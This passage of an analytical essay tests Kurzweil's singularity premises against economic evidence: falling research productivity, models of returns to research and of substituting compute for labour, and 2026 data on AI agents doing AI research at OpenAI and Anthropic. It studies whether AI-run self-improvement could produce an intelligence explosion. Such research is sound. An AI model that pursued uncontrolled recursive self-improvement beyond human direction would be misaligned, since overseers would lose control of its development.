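Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that his critics had cited only the 2001 essay. He had written the 2005 book to address such objections, including the charge that software was "stuck in the mud".

The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of the exchange. Allen and Greaves had written that Kurzweil's laws are not physical laws and will "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared them to the laws of thermodynamics, which make the behaviour of a gas highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that the overall trend is similarly smooth even though individual research projects are unpredictable. He added that his critics had confused a single paradigm with the longer trend, in which the approaching limit of one method pushes researchers towards the next.

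The comparison with gases is weaker than it sounds. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from rules that are the same for every molecule, and a small container holds trillions of them. Computing has changed paradigms only four times, and there is no known rule for predicting how hard the next change will be.

Kurzweil also denied that every circuit in the brain could be unique. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but he put the design information in the genome at only tens of millions of bytes. The design must therefore repeat, and he estimated that the cortex contains about a billion copies of a basic pattern-recognising mechanism. This is a good reply to the claim of uniqueness, but it does not show how long the design would take to work out, because a short set of instructions can produce behaviour that is very hard to analyse.

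On software, Kurzweil cited a report by US presidential science advisers about a standard production-planning problem. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve it fell by a factor of about 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is only one well-chosen problem, but it shows that software can improve quickly.

AI later advanced mainly because developers trained large neural networks on text and images. They did this without first explaining how people think, so Allen and Greaves were wrong that such software had to wait for a science of cognition. Brain scans, which Kurzweil had expected to supply many of the methods, contributed little. But developers used far more computing power and staff each year, so their success does not show that progress had become easier.

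The blog post criticizes Kurzweil for assuming that difficult problems will be solved because earlier ones were. Testing that assumption requires a record of how much effort each solution took.

### Counting researchers

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates new ideas to the effort spent on research and the stock of ideas already found:

dW/dt = c·S·W^φ

W is knowledge and S is the number of researchers. The exponent φ, familiar from the earlier growth equation, combines two opposite effects: old ideas provide tools, and they also use up the easy discoveries. Dividing both sides by W gives the percentage growth rate:

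Growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is c·W^(φ−1), where W is the stock of knowledge and c is a constant. If φ is below 1, productivity falls as knowledge accumulates, so the growth rate of knowledge keeps falling if the number of researchers stays fixed.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured both terms for several industries and products, for individual firms and for the whole US economy. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by skilled workers' pay. A laboratory that spends $50 million when a skilled worker earns $100,000 counts as 500 researchers, even if much of the money goes on equipment. The measure therefore includes the help that researchers get from better tools. This makes it a direct test of Kurzweil's premise, because research productivity would rise if tools improved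 faster than ideas got harder to find.

Research productivity fell almost everywhere. For example, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose more than eighteenfold.

| Field | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 10 years |
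| Corn | Yield | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 years |
| New drugs | Approvals of new compounds | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Listed US firms | Growth of sales, staff or market value | About 10% | 7 years |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 5.1% | 14 years |

The range for corn depends on how widely Bloom's team defined the relevant research. They also studied deaths from cancer and heart disease, measuring progress in years of life saved. Research productivity in that work fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.3, depending on the disease and on how they counted research. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled, although firms that start out growing unusually fast tend to slow down whether or not ideas are getting harder to find. In a follow-up cited by Nintil, a blog on science and technology, Böing and Hünermund found the same decline among firms in China and Germany.

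### A straight line with a different cause

Transistor counts on chips increased by a factor of about 1.16 million between 1971 and 2014, or 20 doublings. Over the same period, the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore needed about 15% more researchers than the one before, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8.

If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, transistor counts would have risen about 700-fold by 2014, according to the same equation. The doubling time would have lengthened from about two years to more than eight, and the curve on Kurzweil's logarithmic chart would have flattened.

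The chart shows a straight line because the industry kept hiring researchers. Kurzweil predicts such a line, but he explains it by computers helping to design better computers. Design software did make the later chips possible, since no team could place billions of transistors by hand. Yet even with that help, an average researcher in 2014 added about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971, because the problems got harder faster than the tools improved.

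The rising number of researchers fits much better with the other feedback in Kurzweil's account, which works through spending. But that feedback makes the law depend on budgets, and money spent on research can't be spent on other things people want. Another century of growth at the same pace would require about 830 times as many chip researchers as in 2014.

Chips are also an unusually easy case. According to Bloom and colleagues, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. If economic productivity grows by 1.5% a year, it doubles in about 46 years, and research effort would have to rise nearly twelvefold in that time. One doubling in chips requires only a 15% increase in research effort. Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly mainly because the industry has achieved so many doublings in a short period.

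### Objections to the measure

The most detailed criticism comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, which begins with the definition of an idea. Bloom's team define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Under that definition, research productivity in chips fell eighteenfold, but it rose about 64,000-fold if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors.

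In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator on an early version of the paper also wonders why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Percentages are the right unit for testing Kurzweil's law because it is a claim about exponential growth. For most other purposes, there may be no right answer. Someone choosing a computer might care about how many more calculations it performs, the percentage gain, or only whether it runs a particular program.

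The criticism weakens the medical results more. For medicine, Bloom's team switched to counting years of life, because life expectancy has grown in a roughly straight line. Guzey's team calculate that in percentage terms, the output of medical research grew by a factor of 2.2 while the number of researchers grew by a factor of 4.2, so productivity fell by a factor of 1.9. If each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, which seems plausible given how steeply the risk of death rises with age, productivity rose by a factor of 1.2. The medical results are therefore weak evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find, and the factor of 25.3 isn't comparable to the factor of 18 for chips.

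They also dispute the count of chip researchers. The eighteenfold figure includes all the research of the main firms, although only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors. Bloom's team made a narrower estimate themselves, which gives an eightfold rise. Guzey and colleagues then make three further assumptions:

- Half of the remaining research had nothing to do with transistor density, which reduces the rise to fourfold.
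- The most talented people moved to software and other fields, and each remaining researcher had a quarter as many ideas. This removes the rise altogether.
- Older, more bureaucratic firms made research twice as hard. Ideas would then have become twice as easy to find.

This tests how fragile the number is, and the critics themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. Their result depends mostly on the assumption about talent, whose size they infer from studies of mathematically gifted children. The eightfold figure has better support. If that figure is right, the 1971 workforce would have raised transistor counts about 1,900-fold by 2014, still a tiny fraction of the actual gain.

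A more serious objection to this premise is that new fields may open fast enough to make up for the exhaustion of old ones. Kurzweil expects each paradigm to run into diminishing returns, and the chip data from 1971 to 2014 all come from a single paradigm. A study of vacuum tubes would also have found diminishing returns, and it would have missed the transistor.

Bloom's team accept that this is possible and turn to the whole economy, which would include any new fields. They find that research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Their measure of progress is total factor productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Guzey's team consider this a terrible measure of innovation. Total factor productivity fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold, crop yields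 rose 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. A better product can even reduce it if the product is free, as when Wikipedia lowered measured output by replacing encyclopaedias that people used to pay for.

These are good reasons to distrust the factor of 41, but they are not enough to overturn the finding that research productivity fell. US research effort rose about 23 times over the period. If research productivity had stayed constant, productivity growth of 1% a year at the start would have reached 23% a year by the end. The unmeasured value of free encyclopaedias and search engines is too small to explain the gap between that figure and actual growth. New fields have kept growth going, but only with a rising number of researchers.

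### When more people meant more ideas

For most of history, the number of people who might have an idea did grow with technology. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this older feedback from three assumptions:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population.
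2. Better technology produces more food from the same land.
3. The extra food supports more surviving children, until income per person falls back to subsistence.

Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which produces hyperbolic growth. Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years. Until the mid-twentieth century, the annual growth rate rose by roughly half a percentage point for each additional billion people.

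He also used something close to a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the model's prediction, though five regions are a small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as size.

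David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) extended the work to total economic output since 10,000 BCE. The model includes random shocks, such as a plague or an unusually inventive century, that affect all later output. When fitted to the whole record, it projects that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limits on natural resources. Growth in recent decades has also been slower than the model predicts.

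The early data are poor. The usual figures for the world's population in 5000 BCE combine guesses about population density with guesses about how much land people occupied. Estimates of early output mostly multiply these populations by a subsistence income, so they are not independent evidence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the reliable data fit another history equally well, in which growth was roughly steady for long periods and jumped with farming and again with industry. That history leaves less room for continuous feedback. It gives no reason to expect another jump at any particular date, though it does not rule one out.

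The feedback stopped in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen below 1% by the early 2020s. As families became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Kremer allowed for this in his model, where population growth eventually falls as income rises.

Research effort kept growing because a larger share of people became researchers. Students stayed in education longer, firms and governments spent more on laboratories, and countries such as China joined in. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, estimated in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person. Most of the rest comes from sources that must eventually level off, such as longer schooling and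 the rising share of workers in research, which cannot exceed 100%.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Cheap computing might restore the feedback if machines could do the work of the missing people. William Nordhaus, whose price data appeared in the previous section, looked for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper revised and published in 2021.

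His tests depend on how easily computing can replace other inputs. Suppose half the cost of a product is computing and half is labour, and making it always requires both in the same proportions. Even if computing becomes free, the cost falls only by half. If computing can also replace the labour, the cost keeps falling as long as computing gets cheaper.

The second case would show up in economic statistics. Buyers would spend a growing share of their money on information goods, productivity and wages would grow faster and faster, and more of national income would go to the owners of capital. Nordhaus found most of these signs missing. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but so slowly that extending the trends put a singularity roughly a century away. The 2021 version of the paper still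 concluded that a singularity was not near.

These results come from a period when computers could not yet do much research. They also predate the recent surge in spending on AI chips, so some of the investment measures would look different with later data. Productivity and wages are better tests than investment because they depend on what the machines accomplish rather than on what investors hope for, but they take longer to change. A machine that can do nine-tenths of a job may have only a modest effect on output until it can do the last tenth.

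### How fast the supply of researchers must grow

The idea production function shows what would make the fourth premise true. Suppose the number of effective researchers rises as some power k of the technology, so that S is proportional to W^k. The equation becomes:

dW/dt = c·W^(φ+k)

The sum φ + k now replaces φ, so growth stays exponential only if the sum reaches 1. In Kremer's model, births kept k high. Since the 1960s, births have added almost nothing to k, and hiring a larger share of the population into research has made up for the loss.

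For chips, where φ is about 0.8, k must be at least 0.2, so each doubling of the technology must come with about 15% more effective researchers, or 11% on Bloom's narrower count. For the economy as a whole, the same reasoning gives a k of about 3.5, although that number has all the faults of total factor productivity. Human researchers cannot meet either requirement indefinitely, because their numbers depend on births and schooling. AI that could replace them might be able to, because a fixed budget would run more copies of it each time computing became cheaper.

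## When AI research done by AI would speed itself up

Kurzweil's fifth premise is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. A company could then add AI researchers by making its software more efficient, because the same computers could run more copies. Each improvement would enlarge the workforce looking for the next one. Whether progress would keep getting faster depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and on how far research can speed up without more computing power.

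### Good's explosion and Kurzweil's trend

The idea of an intelligence explosion, which Kurzweil credits to older writers, comes from a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. He thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects his argument with the current debate about recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

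Kurzweil's law makes different predictions from Good's argument, which does not need a historical trend. Even if computers had improved slowly for a century, the explosion would still follow once one of them became better than people at designing machines. Good therefore predicts a break with the past, though his argument gives no date for it.

Kurzweil expects computers to speed up research long before they can do it alone, since they were already helping engineers design chips decades ago. His law therefore does not depend on machines reaching a threshold of ability. He also expects people to merge with the technology, whereas Good expects machines to surpass them. As a result, Kurzweil predicts a smooth curve of progress, which he extends to particular dates.

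If AI took over all AI research and progress stayed on its old curve, Kurzweil's trend would hold and Good would be wrong about an intelligence explosion. Progress that followed the curve until AI could do the last remaining research tasks, then rose far above it, would show the opposite. Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and sixteen years is a long time for an intelligence explosion.

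Good's argument also establishes only that the machine could design a better one, not how much better. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) imagines a system in which each generation gains half as much as the last. If it starts at 100 and first gains 50, it goes to 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but the system never passes 200, so there is no explosion.

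Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, and whether that means the intelligence of an average person or of the smartest. A practical answer is that people currently do AI research, so the point at which software can replace all of them matters even if human intelligence is nothing special.

Walsh also objected that being good at a task differs from being able to improve how one learns, and that deep learning had not improved its own algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has since found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). The gain is small, but it weakens Walsh's objection because it is the kind of improvement he doubted.

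### The threshold for acceleration

Returns to research, written r, is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it. Suppose a company has spent 100 researcher-years on a piece of software, and spending another 100 makes the software four times as efficient. Total effort has doubled once and efficiency has doubled twice, so r is 2.

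The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. One doubling of the software takes 1/r doublings of total effort, so total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. On a fixed set of computers, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast.
4. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

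Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table starts with a first doubling of one year.

| r | Extra effort for each doubling | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 300% | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings would finish within about 3.4 years. At r = 1, the loop keeps itself going without speeding up. At r = 0.5, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

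Improvements get harder to find in all three cases, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find cannot by itself rule out an explosion. The idea production function from the previous section gives an r of about 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the US economy. Chips are far above the threshold, but software that designs chips cannot enlarge the AI workforce until someone has built the factories and made the chips.

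The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but they may duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ (lambda). If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert expects this kind of loss to grow as companies add more agents and computing power.

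With duplication, r equals λ/(1 − φ), where φ is again how much existing knowledge helps. The threshold is still 1, but acceleration is gentler. If doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 41% (λ = 0.5), all the doublings at r = 2 would take a total of 6.3 years instead of 3.4.

Another simplification is the assumption that each improvement immediately helps with the next. At r = 2, the eleventh doubling takes about eleven days, but a company still has to train and test a new model before it can do any research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

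A fixed generation time would still allow very fast growth. If each generation of AI works for three months before its successor replaces it, then at r = 2 each generation's improvement to the software is eventually the square of the previous one, such as 4-fold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold. This is double exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil claimed for computing in 2001. Good's feedback can therefore lead to Kurzweil's curve if each new machine takes some minimum time to make.

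### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how many times a program's efficiency doubled with how many times the research effort behind it doubled. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software in 2024. For computer vision, they measured efficiency by how much computation a program needed to recognise images with a given accuracy, and found an r of about 1.4. For the chess program Stockfish, they found an r of about 0.8.

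These values lie on opposite sides of the threshold. At 1.4, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and a series that began with a one-year doubling would finish within 5.6 years. At 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last. Whitfill and Wu describe Epoch AI's evidence on this question as imperfect and mixed.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that r could well be high enough for progress to accelerate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of 1.2. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of the range and 61% as long at the top. If values are spread evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 58%.

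Davidson and Houlden state that both Forethought papers draw heavily on the estimates by Besiroglu's team, so the papers do not independently confirm Epoch AI's results.

Research effort is also hard to measure. A count of the researchers in a field includes many who contributed little to the programs in question, and computing power for experiments grew along with the workforce. If the extra computing power produced part of the gain, these estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower for a workforce that grew while its computing power stayed the same.

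Another weakness is that estimates of r based on efficiency alone could be too low, because they miss the effect of more capable software. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of its AI, while more capable software can also take over tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models these effects separately. However, r should fall as software approaches its limits, since no program can be infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden include such limits in their model.

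Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides the feedback into two loops. In one, better algorithms directly make further algorithms easier or harder to find. In the other, they make AI more capable, and the AI then does more of the research. The two loops correspond to φ and k, respectively, in the previous section.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of self-improvement. According to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But even r = 2 requires 41% more effort for each doubling, so the likelihood of an explosion depends on how quickly the difficulty rises.

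### Experiments and computing power

The main objection to an explosion driven by software alone is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Better software can add researchers but not the chips they need to run experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough computers for ten experiments a week, and it replaces the researchers with a thousand AI systems of the same ability. If every idea needs its own full-size experiment, the laboratory still tests ten ideas a week, and the extra 990 systems add nothing. But if the extra systems can choose experiments more carefully, find mistakes before using any computer time, or test ideas on much smaller models, labour partly substitutes for computing power.

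Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which firms change the ratio of computing power to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. At σ = 0, research needs both in fixed proportions. The table shows how much total research effort rises if labour increases while computing power stays fixed. It uses the standard formula with equal weight on each and assumes φ is below 1.

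| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times | No r is high enough |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | Above 2 |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | Above 1 |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that adding AI researchers cannot break. An explosion is then possible only if φ is above 1, meaning each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a fixed human workforce could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

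At σ = 1, the threshold depends on computing power's share of research effort. With Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2, progress would accelerate only if that share were less than about 17%, assuming 1.2 is the return to labour and computing power together. A small disagreement about how much experiments matter can therefore reverse the conclusion.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They checked how the amount of computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The data produced opposite answers:

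- **Counting all research computing:** σ is 2.58, so labour can readily replace computing power.
- **Counting experiments near the size of the largest models:** σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour can hardly replace experiments at all.

The answers differ because one compares wages with the price of computing and the other compares them with the cost of a near-full-size experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research costs. This suggests that computing and researchers' labor are substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept spending a growing share of their money on these experiments anyway, which suggests they could not do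 without them.

Better algorithms do not solve the problem in the second version. If an algorithm halves the computation needed for an experiment, it also lets the company train a more advanced model with the same computers, so full-size experiments still use the same share of the budget.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant over the whole decade, which especially weakens the second estimate. The staff figures also do not separate researchers from sales and support staff. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first estimate, but they point out that if it were right, adding the size of training runs should not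 have changed the answer.

Davidson replied to the objection in a 2025 post that Whitfill and Wu cite. He argues that economists' estimates of substitution are a poor guide to what would happen if a laboratory suddenly had thousands of times as much skilled labour, because they come mostly from ordinary industries, where the ratio of labour to equipment changes modestly. He also expects very capable AI researchers to learn more from each experiment by designing it better, stopping it early if it fails, or working with smaller models. He adds that a company needs only one route to better AI that does not require many large experiments.

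This is a good reason not to treat the ceiling in the table as a physical law. If AI learns to predict the results of full-size experiments from tests a thousandth of the size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many. But Davidson's reply describes what better researchers might do, without measuring how much computing power they would save. Some effects may appear only in large models, and researchers would then have to train one to study them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that training the improved model also takes computing power, even if finding the improvement took none.

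### Naam's estimate of the missing strength

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam uses recent data to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. He puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is the threshold, so it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, better algorithms have to make AI more capable, more capable AI has to do more useful research, and that research has to improve the algorithms further. The strength of the loop is the product of these three links, so moderate losses at each one compound. For example, if each link halves the gain, only one-eighth of the original improvement is left after all three.

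Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI. Its researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) per person, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about seven doublings of AI use for two-thirds of a doubling in experiments, a ratio of about 0.1. In OpenAI's records for the first seven months of 2026, its models also needed human help more often than coding benchmarks suggest. Without help, they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

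If each unit of improvement leads to another 0.1 to 0.2 units, and those lead to further improvements in turn, even this weak loop makes the total 11–25% higher. Most of the improvement still has to come from the company buying more chips and hiring more people.

Naam's estimate is more useful as a measure of the loop in 2026 than as a forecast. The number of tokens is a poor measure of research labour, since developers can use many of them on minor tasks. The number of experiments doesn't show whether the experiments got better, and a shortage of chips may have limited how many were run. Most importantly, AI was not yet doing all the research. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Reducing that share to a hundredth raises the limit to a hundred times. The loop could therefore become much stronger as AI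 takes over the remaining tasks, even if r stays the same.

Naam accepts that AI may eventually do research without human help but argues that full automation would not remove diminishing returns. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and calls for better data.

Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, examines the assumption that more AI researchers will produce proportionally more progress. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, the opposite of the effect that duplicated work would have.

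Gains are much smaller in the experiments that Naam reviews. When many agents work on the same hard problem, performance often rises by at most a fixed amount each time their number grows by the same factor. Suppose research output starts at 100 and rises by 10 with each doubling of the workforce, while the research needed to double software also starts at 100 but rises by 10% with each doubling. After the workforce and software have each doubled twenty times, output is 300 but the research needed is 673, so doubling software takes more than twice as long as at the start.

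These results would rule out an explosion if they applied to AI research as a whole. But a research programme contains many separate problems, and Naam notes that output can rise in proportion to the number of workers when jobs are independent. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but Naam points out that the number of agents does not show how much each agent added.

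The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Smith sets against Naam's, argues for a much stronger loop. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check many of the results and AI can practise on them thousands of times. He also expects automated researchers to work around the clock and about ten times as fast as people, so that each does roughly 50 times as much in a week.

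Greater speed makes the early doublings much shorter, although it does not change r. If human researchers take a year to double the efficiency of their software, AI researchers working 50 times as fast would take about a week, provided that computing power did not limit them. Even at r = 0.5, the next five doublings would take two, four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two weeks. The software would become 64 times as efficient in about fourteen months, and the seventh doubling would be the first to take longer than the year human researchers needed.

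## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Kurzweil's fifth premise, that AI will take over the making of better AI, had partly come true by the autumn of 2026, as data from two developers show. OpenAI published two sets of records on how its researchers use AI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let outside evaluators study its internal data for eleven weeks. At both companies, AI did much of the work that people used to do by hand, but people still chose what to work on. It is harder to establish how much faster the models improve as a result.

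### From more AI use to better AI

A claim that AI has sped up research can refer to any of four quantities:

- Use of AI: how long AI systems run on researchers' behalf, or what that costs.
- Tasks completed: the share of assignments that AI finishes correctly.
- Research speedup: how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would without.
- Rate of improvement: how quickly new models outperform old ones.

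A large rise in one of these often produces a much smaller rise in the next. Most of the use comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. An agent can run all night and still fail, and several agents can repeat each other's work. In Naam's figures from OpenAI, tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold.

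Completed tasks, in turn, speed up research only if they were holding it up. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law:

Speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here f is the share of the work that AI helps with, and s is how many times as fast AI makes that share. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work then takes 65% as long, so the researcher works 1.54 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the researcher would work only 1.67 times as fast.

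The factor of eight comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that the figure still implies that each researcher's output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

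The speedup depends on how far extra code can make up for scarce thinking time. If it cannot, Amdahl's law applies, and thinking time limits the overall speedup. If output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of 0.4, eight times as much code gives 2.3 times the output.

When research speeds up, models' rate of improvement rises by a smaller factor, because some of the improvement comes from added computing power. If half of each year's improvement comes from more computing power and half from research, doubling the speed of research makes models improve 1.5 times as fast, and tripling it makes them improve twice as fast.

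### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) compares the hours the company's agents run with the hours its research staff work. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), citing OpenAI's next report, puts October use at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. That is about eight agent-workdays per working day for someone who works five days a week. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

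The later report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The table also includes two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

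| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader phases of research between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An average over such different tasks depends heavily on which ones people give to agents, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed their selection as the models improved. Success rates could rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned which jobs agents do well, or understate the improvement if researchers moved on to harder jobs.

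Grading adds more uncertainty. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge the outcome of each session and estimated how long a person would have needed. It left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. A task could count as a success even if a person had helped, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

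OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. The agents were especially good at troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

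The main ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

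In a staff survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, each remaining person does the work of 1.67 people without agents. This rough estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but it is far below the elevenfold rise in agent hours.

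OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than use or output. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining ones take up more of people's time. Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025.

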